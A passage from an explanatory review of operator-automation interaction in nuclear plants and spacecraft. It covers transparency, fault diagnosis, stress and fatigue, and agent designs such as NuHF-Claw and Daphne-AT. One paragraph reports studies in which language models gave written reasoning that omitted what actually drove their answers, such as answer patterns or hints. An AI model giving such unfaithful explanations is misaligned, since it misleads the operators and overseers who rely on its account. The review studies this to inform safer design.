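After noticing a difference, the operator has to find its source. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) separates elementary failures, such as a programming error or a lost power supply, from systemic ones, in which the automation may be working as designed. Even when the agent reports that it is healthy, it may be acting on a bad sensor reading, masking a failed component, counteracting another automatic system, or running outside the conditions it was designed for.

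Pilots faced a systemic failure in the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Software pushed the aircraft's nose down whenever a sensor reported too steep an angle, and in both crashes the sensor was wrong. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) recount in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* that Boeing had left the software out of the operations manual and out of the training for pilots moving to the new model. The crews felt the nose drop repeatedly, but no display linked the movement to the software, so they had no good way to tell whether the software was causing it.

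A control room crew that mistakes an agent's error for a plant fault may start the wrong procedure, and one that makes the opposite mistake may switch off an agent that is keeping the plant stable. In 2024 the Halden researchers were preparing for this kind of confusion with experiments on single operators at a simulated small reactor, in which the automation keeps pursuing its goal after a component fails.

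### What a display should show

Transparency is how far a display shows what the agent is doing, why, and what it will do next. The display should also show the limits of the agent's competence. Half an hour into the leak, the feedwater controller's display should show that the controller is holding the valve 55 per cent open, instead of the normal 40, to keep the level from falling. It should also show that the controller will reach its limit, a fully open valve, in 90 minutes at the present rate, and that it cannot recognise a leak. The controller's next step might be to sound an alarm at 70 per cent and ask the operator to take over well before 100.

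Jessie Chen and colleagues set out the leading design model for the US military. It arranges such information in three layers: the agent's goals and actions, its reasons, and the outcomes it predicts. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the tests of this model and found the evidence weak. Extra layers improved task performance in some experiments but not consistently, and the few gains in situation awareness were small. Designers had also put the same information in different layers, so the experiments did not all test the same model.

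Better evidence for nuclear plants comes from *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019; in print 2021), which reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator. All three used conventional automation. In the first two, crews performed better with new displays that showed the workings of controllers, protections, interlocks that block unsafe commands, and other automation attached to individual pieces of equipment. In the third, automation carried out the steps of procedures and separate displays showed its activity, but this benefit did not appear.

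The third experiment most closely resembles work with an agent, and Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in extending the principle to agents. One failure to find a benefit does not show that there is none. A plausible cause of the difference is that a note beside a valve symbol appears where the operator is already looking, while a separate agent display is one more thing to check. Skraaning and colleagues cite a 2009 Halden experiment in which transparency overloaded operators and distracted them from their main tasks.

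Letting people choose how much they see may not help with overload. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, using a decision aid for controlling uninhabited vehicles. People used the aid more accurately when it was more transparent, but they gained nothing further from choosing the level of transparency themselves instead of having it fixed.

Hiding how automation works makes sense if the operator will never have to intervene. Drivers, for example, don't need to follow how electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid. Boeing wrongly assumed that its software would never need intervention either. When operators may have to intervene, Oxstrand and colleagues suggest that they are more likely to monitor a machine if the display makes monitoring easy.

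### Explanations from a language model

Engineers can make an agent understandable by building it from rules that people can read, or by explaining an opaque one afterwards. Skraaning and colleagues expected the smartest systems in future plants to be opaque. They proposed "attainable comprehension" for these systems, in which operators get a simplified rationale to justify their trust. However, a false rationale could also lead operators to trust the system.

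A language model can produce a fluent rationale for almost any answer. If an operator asks why it named a certain steam generator, the model composes a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, including its own answer. That explanation may not match the computation that led to the answer. Reasoning the model writes before answering can affect the answer, but may leave out other influences.

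Miles Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023. They gave models worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then favoured A on new questions, but their step-by-step explanations gave other reasons and did not mention the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model trained to reason at length. When the model used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Neither experiment involved operators or plant data, and later models may do better.

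A model's explanation is therefore weak evidence of how it reached its answer, though it may still contain good evidence about the plant. An operator can check a claim such as "Level is rising in generator B" on an instrument. A display should link each such claim to its reading and keep it separate from the model's account of its own reasoning. Engineers can test what affects the model's answers by changing one reading at a time in a simulator and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

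### The isolation condenser at Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, staff at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan misjudged whether a cooling system was running, and they had no way to check from the control room. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, which carries steam from the reactor through tubes in a tank of water. The steam condenses and gravity returns the water to the reactor. The water in the tank boils, and its steam is visible as it leaves the building. The condenser needs no pump, but its valves must be open. An automatic circuit closes them if a condenser pipe appears to have broken, and its designers made it do the same if it lost power.

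The earthquake had already cut off mains power, and emergency diesel generators were supplying Unit 1. According to the US National Research Council's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* (2014), the unit lost these generators at 15:37, when the tsunami flooded the site, and lost battery power at 15:46. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimates that the loss of power left the condenser's valves almost completely closed, and that the condenser did no cooling from then on. The flood also disabled the lamps and gauges that would have shown this. Someone who knew that the condenser worked without pumps could easily have expected it to keep cooling.

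Some battery power returned for a while, and lamps showed that two valves outside the containment were closed. The crew opened them at 18:18 and saw steam, which soon stopped. At 18:25 they closed one of the valves again. According to TEPCO, the plant's owner, they did so partly because the loss of steam suggested that the valves inside the containment had closed automatically. Their reasoning was sound, but TEPCO later calculated that the water had fallen to the top of the fuel at 17:46, half an hour before the crew tried the valves.

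The site's emergency centre depended on the control room for information about the reactor. *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter of the government investigation's interim report, describes how staff there wrote incoming reports on whiteboards while their leader read them out over a microphone. Head office listened by teleconference. Both groups assumed that the condenser was working. News that the crew had opened the valves was consistent with this assumption, and both groups kept it after the valves were closed seven minutes later.

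An unlit lamp could mean a closed valve, an open valve or a dead circuit. A battery-backed display reading "position unknown since 15:46" would have given the emergency centre a reason to ask about the valves. The display could also have shown that the circuit closes the valves when it loses power. Shortly before midnight, workers restored a gauge and found very high pressure inside the containment, and the site superintendent began to doubt that the condenser was running.

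## Stress, fatigue and the agent's view of the operator

The crew of Unit 1 at Fukushima had to work out the state of the isolation condenser in a dark control room during aftershocks. Monitoring takes attention, memory and judgement, and operators have less of all three when they are frightened, overloaded or short of sleep. An agent might adapt its help to the operator's condition, but it would first have to estimate that condition.

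### What strain does to operators

A little stress helps people concentrate. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) advises NRC risk analysts to count stress as harmful mainly in situations beyond the crew's experience or training.

Stress narrows attention. The psychologist J. A. Easterbrook reviewed earlier experiments in 1959 and concluded that highly aroused people keep up with their main task but miss peripheral information. Stress also reduces working memory, the handful of facts a person can hold in mind at once, and makes people decide hastily. In 1987 Giora Keinan gave students multiple-choice problems on a computer and threatened some of them with electric shocks. The threatened students often answered before they had looked at all the options.

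Both studies suggest how stress could affect the use of an agent, though neither involved one. An operator concentrating on one display may accept a diagnosis shown there without considering alternatives, and may miss the same diagnosis on a side screen.

People check less when their workload is high, as the gauge-monitoring experiments of the early 1990s showed. Busy operators may also reject help, either because advice takes time to read or because it conflicts with what they already believe. At Three Mile Island, emergency cooling pumps started automatically, and the operators cut back the flow because they thought the cooling circuit was too full.

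Ferguson's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* describes a laboratory study at Washington State University in which sleep-deprived people found it harder to adapt to the unexpected. A tired operator might accept an agent's diagnosis for good reasons and then hold on to it after the readings have changed.

Isolation affects crews over weeks or months. In *COSMIC*, Xygkou-Tsiamoulou, Covaci and colleagues (2026) list its strains, which include disturbed sleep rhythms, monotony, delayed contact with Earth and a fall in morale partway through a mission. They built a companion agent that combines a language model with an animated face and remembers earlier conversations. They are testing it on people living in a sealed habitat on Earth to simulate a space mission.

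In a pilot, participants' average perceived stress score fell from 18.4 before the mission to 17.0 after it, and their average loneliness score fell from 40.4 to 36.6. The pilot had no comparison group, and people may feel better because a mission is over. The sample was also probably very small. Xygkou-Tsiamoulou and colleagues do not give the number of participants, but all 16 average ratings of the agent's character are multiples of 0.2, as they would be with five people.

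These participants rated the agent 4.4 for friendliness but 2.2 for trustworthiness, although it did better on a separate trust questionnaire. The agent can also guide users through procedures for simulated spacewalks, and its developers expect the combination of emotional and practical support to build trust. That trust could be hazardous if a lonely astronaut comes to like the agent and stops checking its instructions.

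### A wrong diagnosis in a simulated spacecraft

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied what people do when a usually correct aid makes a mistake. They used AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, with conventional automation as the adviser.

When a valve leaks or a sensor fails in AutoCAMS, an alarm comes on. The participant has to find the cause, order the right repair, and control the affected supply by hand during the 60-second repair. Each reading stays hidden until the participant clicks on it and then appears for ten seconds, so the experimenters knew which readings each person had opened. Participants also had to log the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon to confirm the radio link.

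The first experiment had 56 engineering students in four equal groups. The first group worked without an aid. The second had an aid that named the fault, the third had one that also listed the necessary actions, and the fourth had one that carried out those actions once the student agreed. All three aids gave 18 correct diagnoses over two hours. The students who used them identified nearly every fault, while the unaided group identified about 91 per cent.

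The aid's nineteenth diagnosis was wrong, and 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed it, while 13 of the 14 unaided students identified the same fault correctly. The experimenters had told the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis. Students were not significantly more or less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis when the aid did more of the work.

Too little checking explains only some of these errors, because 11 of the 18 had opened every reading they needed. Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it kept their usual pace, apparently without taking the readings in.

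Manzey and colleagues tested this explanation in a second experiment with 88 students, all using the aid that carried out repairs. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what they had seen. Eleven students had accepted it. Six had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other five had opened them all, but four of these could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of the four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, although it was much lower than normal.

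Half of the 88 students saw the aid make a mistake at the start of the session. Only 2 of these 44 accepted its later wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen no mistake. Among students who worked with the aid for two hours, those who had seen the early mistake slowly regained trust in the aid but continued to open about 97 per cent of the necessary readings, while those who had not seen a mistake opened 92 per cent.

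### After a night awake

The same researchers ran a related experiment on sleep loss. Each of 32 students worked one session in the daytime and another from four to eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. Half had an aid that only named the fault, and half had one that also carried out the repair. The aid made its first mistake near the end of the second session, which was the night session for half of the students and the daytime session for the rest.

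Seven of the 16 rested students followed the wrong diagnosis, but only one of the 16 tired students did. At night, students opened 97 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 per cent by day, and took about three seconds longer before ordering a repair. They also reported more effort and were slower to confirm the radio link. They seem to have protected the main task by working harder at it and letting a side task slip.

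This is good evidence that tired people can compensate for a while, but not that fatigue makes crews safer. An alarm announced every fault, so nobody had to notice one unprompted. The students knew the session would end after a few hours, whereas an astronaut may sleep badly for months. The two groups also did their sessions in opposite orders, which may have affected how they treated the aid.

The aid that carried out repairs allowed tired students to deal with faults as fast as rested ones. When the experimenters took it away, the students who had relied on it were slower at night than by day. Students whose aid had only named the fault found returning to manual work no harder at night than by day. Fatigue therefore seems to strengthen the lumberjack effect.

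### How nuclear risk analysts count stress

Risk analysts often use SPAR-H, a method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC, to estimate the chance that a crew will fail at a task. It starts with a nominal error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for a simple action, such as pressing a button.

The analyst then rates eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of displays and controls, fitness for duty (which includes fatigue), and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier, which is 1 for ordinary conditions. In the method's 2005 manual, barely adequate time multiplies the probability of a wrong diagnosis by 10. High stress multiplies it by 2, extreme stress by 5, and a highly complex problem by 5.

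Multiplying several adverse factors can give a probability above 1, which is impossible, so SPAR-H has a correction:

HEP = (NHEP × PSF) ÷ (NHEP × (PSF − 1) + 1)

HEP is the human error probability, NHEP is the nominal one, and PSF is the product of the multipliers. In effect, the formula multiplies the odds of failure instead of the probability.

Take an illustrative crew that must find a ruptured steam generator tube while its instruments disagree. The analyst rates the problem as highly complex and the time as barely adequate, so these two factors alone give a product of 10 × 5 = 50. The result then depends on the rating for stress:

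| Stress rating | Product of multipliers | Simple multiplication | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal (× 1) | 50 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| High (× 2) | 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Extreme (× 5) | 250 | 2.50 | 0.72 |

With extreme stress, the nominal odds of 1 to 99 become 250 to 99, a probability of 250 ÷ 349, or 0.72. The crew must also carry out the right action. If the time and complexity of that action are ordinary, extreme stress raises its error probability from 0.001 to 0.005. The chance of failing at either part is 0.716 + 0.005 − (0.716 × 0.005), still about 0.72. This case is deliberately severe. According to Whaley and colleagues, error probabilities for a crew responding to an accident normally fall between 0.0001 and 0.1.

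They also warn against counting the same influence twice. If the crew is under stress only because it has so little time, the analyst should penalise the short time and leave stress at or near nominal. That judgement alone can cut the corrected result from 0.72 to 0.34.

The rule for when to apply the correction creates another difficulty. Under the 2005 manual, analysts use it only when at least three factors are adverse. With nominal stress, the example has two adverse factors, so its value stays at 0.50 without correction. High stress adds a third, and the corrected value is also 0.50, so doubling the stress multiplier has almost no effect on the result. Whaley and colleagues apply the correction only when the uncorrected result is above 1. Taken literally, their rule gives a probability of 1.00 for high stress but only 0.72 for extreme stress.

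The multipliers have a weak basis. In 2007 Boring and Blackman published *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* because the method's documents did not clearly explain where the values came from. Most come from a 1983 handbook that was written for control rooms with dials and switches and relied heavily on expert judgement. Herberger and Boring add that probabilities for a whole task do not necessarily hold for its individual steps, and an agent that tried to judge risk click by click would need probabilities for those steps.

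SPAR-H remains useful for finding the tasks in a plant that most need more time or better procedures. It cannot measure how stressed a particular operator is at a given moment, and none of its eight factors covers working with an agent.

### Estimating an operator's state

The operator's actions are the easiest evidence of stress or fatigue to collect. An agent that receives every click and command can detect late responses, repeated corrections and missed log entries. In the sleep experiment, fatigue slowed responses to the radio icon even though the diagnoses stayed accurate.

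An eye tracker can record where operators look and for how long. Slow blinks and drooping eyelids suggest sleepiness. Pupils widen with mental effort, but also in dim light. Gaze shows only where the eyes were pointing, so the AutoCAMS students who opened the right readings without taking them in might have appeared to be careful checkers in eye-tracking data.

Physiological sensors measure the body more directly. The intervals between heartbeats tend to become more even under mental load, and electrodes on the scalp pick up electrical rhythms from the brain. In 1995 Alan Pope and colleagues at NASA used these rhythms to switch a task between a person and conventional automation. One of the indices they tried was:

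engagement = beta ÷ (alpha + theta)

Beta brain rhythms tend to strengthen when people are alert, while alpha and theta rhythms tend to strengthen when people are relaxed or drowsy. The system gave the task to the person when engagement fell and returned it to the automation when engagement rose.

A modern agent could record each operator's normal readings during routine work, compare them with readings from the last few minutes, and combine several signs into one estimate. If the operator seemed overloaded, the agent could shorten its advice, hold back messages that can wait, or ask a colleague to check a diagnosis.

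The AutoCAMS results suggest that an agent taking over tasks from an operator should start with side tasks, such as the carbon dioxide log, and leave the operator involved in diagnosis and repair. Tired participants neglected a side task but checked diagnoses well, and they had trouble resuming repairs that the aid had been doing for them.

### NuHF-Claw, from input to safety gate

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, April 2026) describes an agent system that estimates how likely an operator is to make an error and limits its own actions accordingly. The researchers, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tested the design on a simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor.

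The system takes in 33 plant measurements from the simulator. A neural network compares how they change over time with known patterns to identify the event that has begun. In the test, it correctly identified that the generator had lost its connection to one of the plant's electrical supply lines.

Another component turns the written procedure into a path through the control screens. Given an instruction to check a temperature, it finds the menus and buttons that lead to the reading. It works from a fixed map of the interface, which should stop a language model from inventing a button or a step.

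A simulated operator then follows this path. It runs on ACT-R, a computer model of how people see, remember and move, and a language model writes the code for each task. The simulation gives a typical time for the task. NuHF-Claw assumes that real times spread around this value in a lognormal distribution with a shape parameter of 0.28. The chance of running out of time is then:

P(too late) = 1 − Φ(ln(time available ÷ median time) ÷ 0.28)

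Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the median time is 10 minutes and the crew has 12 (illustrative numbers), the chance of being too late is about 26 per cent. If the crew has 15 minutes, it falls to about 7 per cent.

A component built on a language model estimates the chance of a cognitive error from conditions such as workload and the complexity of the event. It follows a newer NRC method than SPAR-H. A complex case takes up to 150 seconds, so the estimate could be out of date by the time it arrives if the event is moving fast.

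The safety gate combines the two estimates in a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities affect one another. If the overall risk is low, the system may help the operator move through the screens. If the risk is high, it may only suggest an action and explain the danger, and it needs the operator's approval before carrying out the action.

This keeps the decision with the operator, but it requires approval just when the system estimates that the operator is most likely to make an error. The AutoCAMS students who agreed to the wrong repair show that such approval can be a weak safeguard. A check by a second crew member might give more protection.

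NuHF-Claw also has limited information about the human operator. It estimates mental workload from the simulated operator, which can show that a long sequence of clicks is demanding but not that the real one slept badly. Xiao and colleagues leave eye tracking, pupil measurements and brain recordings to future work.

Three graduate students in nuclear science were trained on the simulator and offered a reward for speed to put them under pressure. Each spent 20 to 40 minutes working through a reactor shutdown. In the discussion of the results, the number of participants is six instead of three. Six would fit better with the roughly three hours of data reported, since three people working for at most 40 minutes each could have produced only two hours.

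Xiao and colleagues report that the predicted times closely matched the recorded cursor movements, and that the workload estimates agreed with participants' later questionnaire answers. They did not include licensed operators, compare people working with and without the system, or report how many unsafe suggestions the gate stopped. The test therefore offers some support for the model of how long tasks take, but it does not show that the gate improves safety.

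### Errors, bad timing and reasons to hide

Any system that assesses an operator's state will sometimes be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator is overloaded for one minute in 20, and the agent recognises 90 per cent of these minutes but also flags 10 per cent of the normal ones. Only about a third of its warnings will be right. If the agent takes over a task at each warning, it will mostly interrupt an operator who is coping. Missed overload may do more harm than false warnings, because a crew that expects the agent to step in may wait too long before asking for help.

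Even when the agent reads the operator's state correctly, it can help at a bad time. If it takes over a valve while the operator is adjusting it, the operator has to work out mid-task what has changed. The help can also switch on and off repeatedly. The agent takes over a task, the operator's readings improve, the agent returns the task, and the overload comes back.

Designers can reduce this switching by setting a lower threshold for ending help than for starting it, and by allowing changes only between steps, although there may be few pauses between steps in an emergency. A single button for requesting help would let the operator decide the timing, as most of the sources in the NRC staff review preferred, and would need no sensors, but an overloaded operator may not think to press it.

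Sensing an operator's condition also means collecting private information. Whaley and colleagues list illness, medicines, drug use and bad personal news among fitness problems. An employer could use signs of these to discipline an operator, and a space agency could use them to choose the next crew. The COSMIC team replaces names in its conversation logs with codes and deletes the audio after transcribing it. But in a crew of four, anyone who knows the mission could probably guess who was speaking.

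Operators who expect such consequences have a reason to hide fatigue. In a 2022 survey by William Hoffman and colleagues, more than half of the US pilots who responded said they had avoided medical care for fear of losing permission to fly. Control room staff and astronauts face a similar risk to their careers. A tired operator could drink coffee before a shift or keep looking at the display so that the tracker doesn't detect fatigue, and the agent would then treat the operator as rested.

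US rules limit control room operators to 16 hours of work in any 24 and let them declare themselves too tired to work. The second rule depends on operators being honest, which is more likely if admitting fatigue has no bad consequences for them. An agent could keep its estimates of their fatigue at the console and delete them after each shift, so that managers never see them. Investigators would want the same records after an accident, so a plant or space agency would have to decide beforehand who may read them and for what purpose.

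## Finding faults and following procedures with an adviser

Rested and attentive operators also misdiagnose faults, because the same few readings can fit several causes. An agent can help by keeping track of the possible causes and finding an observation that would distinguish between them. It can also do harm by offering a wrong explanation first.

### Diagnosing a fault together

*Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a clogged filter and a faulty sensor that look identical in a spacecraft's telemetry. Suppose the reading for airflow through a filter drops (the details that follow are illustrative). The agent raises an alert and shows when the drop began and what else changed at the time. The crew can add what no sensor records, such as that a crewmate shook out a dusty cloth nearby.

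The agent then lists the causes that fit. It can search hundreds of past faults in a moment, but it can only list causes that its developers or data included, so the crew should be able to add others.

Next, they look for an observation that would come out differently under each cause. Bayes' rule shows how much an observation is worth:

odds after = odds before × P(observation | clogged filter) ÷ P(observation | faulty sensor)

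Suppose a clogged filter and a faulty sensor are equally likely at first. Reading the same sensor again gives a likelihood ratio of about 1, so the odds barely change. Looking at the filter is more useful. If 90 per cent of clogged filters look blocked, and 20 per cent of filters look blocked when only the sensor is faulty, a blocked-looking filter multiplies the odds of a clog by 4.5 and raises its probability from 50 to about 82 per cent. A clean-looking filter multiplies the odds by 0.10 ÷ 0.80 and lowers the probability to about 11 per cent. The agent can work out which observation would be most useful, but a person usually has to make it.

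The crew then chooses a procedure. The agent can find the written steps for changing the filter, but the crew has to judge whether this is a good time to stop the fan. Afterwards they check that the repair worked, preferably with a different instrument. If carbon dioxide in the cabin falls but the airflow reading stays low, the airflow sensor was probably faulty too.

A wrong explanation adopted early can persist. People tend to look for readings that fit what they already believe and to find excuses for the rest. Each excuse may be reasonable, but nobody considers how many there are. Colleagues who arrive later hear the explanation along with the facts. An agent can strengthen the effect, as it did for the AutoCAMS participants who remembered a normal nitrogen flow because the aid's wrong diagnosis implied one. A language model may also build its answer around a theory in the operator's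 question. When the crew first settles on a cause, it can guard against this by writing down which reading would prove that cause wrong.

### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island stopped. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, and the reactor tripped eight seconds after the first pump stopped. All of this was normal. The valve should have closed about five seconds later, but it stuck open. A control room light showed that the power holding it open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

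The valve sat on top of the pressuriser, a partly steam-filled tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling water. Operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water the whole system held. They had learned in training never to let the tank fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control.

Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and injected about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute. The pressuriser level kept rising, and within a few minutes the operators cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The reactor was losing water, but steam bubbles soon formed in it and pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the level there rose while the system emptied. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators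 had left the injection alone.

Over the next two hours, more signs of the leak appeared, and the crew found another explanation for each or could not explain it:

| Sign | The crew's response | Actual cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pressuriser level rose while pressure fell | Too much water; cut the injection | Water was escaping and steam was displacing the rest |
| The pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F (141°C) | Leftover heat, and a small leak they already knew about | Reactor water was still flowing through the pipe |
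| Water collected in the sump of the containment building | Source unknown; stopped the sump pumps | The tank that received the leaking water had overflowed |
| The main coolant pumps shook violently | Risk of damage; switched the pumps off | The pumps were moving steam mixed with water |

The pipe temperature had become a less useful sign of an open relief valve. Under one procedure, 200°F meant that the valve was open. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered readings of about 198°F in ordinary operation. A reading just above 200°F therefore did little to distinguish an open valve from the existing leak. A reading of 285°F was much harder to dismiss, although Zewe recalled seeing only about 230°F. He also expected the pipe to take some time to cool after the valve had closed. A plot of the temperature over half an hour would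 have tested this explanation, because leftover heat fades.

More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the printer that logged them fell more than an hour behind. Eight minutes in, an operator discovered that two closed valves were keeping emergency water from the steam generators, and opened them. This fault had little effect on the outcome, but it gave the crew something to think about other than the more important one. George Kunder, a senior engineer who arrived at about 4:45, noticed that he had never seen such a high level together with such low pressure, but nobody traced the combination to its cause.

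At 6:22 someone closed a second valve, the block valve, in the line with the stuck one, and the pressure began to rise. Accounts differ on who suggested it. An engineer from the reactor's manufacturer had asked about the block valve by telephone, but one operator credited a supervisor from the next shift and testified that the crew could think of nothing else to try. The crew could have made this test in the first few minutes with little downside. After closing the valve, they waited almost another hour before restoring full injection, and by 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core was out of the water.

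An agent might have kept "relief valve stuck open" on its list, given the falling pressure and the hot pipe, and suggested closing the block valve, but only if its developers had known the pattern. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The level rose, the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the injection there too. They closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor had been at only 9 per cent power. According to the President's Commission, engineers at the manufacturer, a power company and the NRC each saw the danger, but no warning reached the other plants. Three Mile Island's procedure for a stuck valve omitted the fact that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed the block valve, and software built from the procedures of the time would have had the same gap.

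### Daphne-AT in the laboratory and the habitat

Daphne-AT is a virtual assistant for dealing with faults in a spacecraft's life support equipment, developed at Texas A&M University with NASA funding. It compares live telemetry with stored information about known faults, as Selva, Josan and colleagues describe in *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*. Most of its answers come from a knowledge graph, a network of several hundred entries that links components to their faults and faults to the procedures that fix them. Because it relies mainly on this graph, the studies of Daphne-AT provide little evidence about advisers built on large language models.

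In the laboratory study, 12 people with a scientific or technical background and an average age of 25 dealt with simulated life support faults in a three-dimensional computer model of a habitat. Each had five faults to resolve in a session with the assistant and five in a session without it. *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants resolved an average of 4.1 faults with the assistant and 2.7 without it (p = 0.002). Their workload score on a standard NASA questionnaire was 45.5 with the assistant and 66.0 without it (p = 0.002). They rated their situation awareness at 5.19 with the assistant and 4.41 without it, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

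The journal paper that followed in 2025 reports that last result more cautiously. Participants resolved more faults in less time and with less mental workload, but their total situation awareness did not change significantly. Scores did improve on two parts of the questionnaire, with participants reporting that the task demanded less of their attention and that they understood the situation better. These are self-ratings, and people may feel well informed when a screen names the fault for them, whether or not they could explain it themselves.

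The habitat study took place in NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), a sealed building in Houston where crews of four live for 45 days as if on a space mission. In the first mission, from October to December 2021, each crew member worked alone on six faults, three with the assistant and three without. The four then worked together on six harder faults, again using the assistant for three.

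After that mission, Selva and colleagues wrote that all results so far showed significant improvements in performance, workload and situation awareness. But Texas A&M Engineering, the college's news service, reports that over the complete campaign the assistant made no significant difference to how long habitat crews took to resolve faults. The news service says there were eight crews of four, whereas Josan (2024), in *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation*, reports four missions and 16 participants. Josan's figures are more likely to be right because she worked on the study.

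Selva thinks training explains part of the difference between the two studies. The laboratory participants were graduate students, while the habitat crews included engineers and pilots. The crews also had more time with the assistant and more faults to practise on. Someone who already knows the fault gains little from being told its name. A sample of 16 could also be too small to detect a moderate benefit. Even so, the result is a reason not to predict how much an assistant will help astronauts from how much it helps students.

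Josan found smaller differences in trust. Average scores on a standard questionnaire were 30.7 in the laboratory, 26.0 for individual work in the habitat and 30.6 for group work there. The standard errors were about 3, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

Speech recognition worked worse in the habitat than in the laboratory, probably because the walls echoed, and the software confused words such as "two" and "too". Crew members with their hands inside equipment needed to talk to the assistant without touching anything. Dutta and colleagues eventually dropped the language interface for the campaign.

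This first version of Daphne-AT could not accept observations from the crew, so its diagnosis stayed the same even if an astronaut saw that the filter was clean. The developers began work on a version that asks the crew for such observations and uses the answers to revise its ranking of causes.

*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) later tested how Daphne should present doubtful diagnoses. Participants saw verbal ratings of how likely each cause was in one session, and numbers with detailed reasons in the other. They did significantly worse when the evidence left the cause uncertain, and the detailed explanations helped most in those cases. This makes sense because an operator who can see why two causes are about equally likely also knows what to check next, while the extra text mainly takes time to read when one cause is obvious.

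### Keeping the evidence outside the language model

A chat with a language model is a poor place to store a diagnosis because the model works from the text of the conversation. In that text, a guess from ten minutes ago may look the same as a measurement, and a check that was never made can be treated as one that found nothing. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, October 2026) describes a design that avoids this by having a separate program keep the record.

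This program, the triage state manager, stores the possible causes, their ranking and every piece of evidence, with its source, time, place and quality. It has separate entries for a measurement that found nothing, a measurement that failed and one that nobody made. The language model handles the conversation and proposes what to find out next, but it cannot change the record directly or set the ranking. Other software checks the model's requests against fixed rules. The model may choose observations from an approved list, but any consequential change to the vehicle needs the crew's permission, except for emergency steps approved in advance.

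Lopez-Francos and colleagues illustrate the design with a false alarm on the International Space Station on 14 January 2015. The alarm indicated that ammonia, a toxic coolant, might be leaking into the cabin through a heat exchanger. Software shut off ventilation, and the crew retreated to the Russian part of the station. Flight controllers did not see the other signs that a leak should have produced, and they traced the alarm to a faulty indication from a data-handling computer. Restarting the computer cleared the alarm, and air measurements found no ammonia.

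A crew on the way to Mars could not wait for controllers to do this. In the adapted scenario, ventilation stops automatically and the agent tells the crew to move to a safe area. It then asks whether anyone noticed haze, droplets, irritation or odd noises before leaving. Nobody did, which makes a real leak less likely but does not rule it out. A free-flying robot in the closed module goes to the heat exchanger, takes pictures and measures the air. It finds no ammonia, and separate diagnostics show that the data-handling computer is in an inconsistent state, so a false indication is now the most likely explanation. The crew approves a restart of the computer, and the alarm clears. The agent still does not declare the module safe, because that requires an independent measurement of the cabin air and the crew's confirmation.

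The crew stays out for so long because a leak can remain too likely even after both the crew and the robot have found nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that a leak and a false alarm are equally likely at first. Suppose also that a crew would notice nothing in 40 per cent of real leaks, that the robot would miss 10 per cent of them, and that neither would ever report a leak that was not there. If neither finds a leak, the odds of one fall from 1 to 0.4 and then to 0.04, a chance of about 4 per cent. The computer is then probably at fault, but the risk is still far too high to open the door. If the robot measured in the wrong place and would have missed half of all leaks, the chance of a leak is about 17 per cent.

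The design makes an early mistake easier to find, because anyone can look up why a cause moved up or down the list. It does not ensure that the list contains the right cause. The ranking could also count two readings as separate evidence when both passed through the same faulty computer. To avoid this, the record has to show where each reading came from, and the ranking has to take that source into account.

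The system has not yet had a crew trial. Lopez-Francos and colleagues built a prototype with a small talking robot as the crew interface and a wheeled robot in place of the free-flyer, and ran the language models locally. They report one complete demonstration, with simulated telemetry and a simulated ammonia reading, which showed that the parts work together. They leave measurements of diagnostic accuracy, workload and trust to future studies, possibly in a NASA habitat that simulates life on Mars.

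### Procedures on a screen

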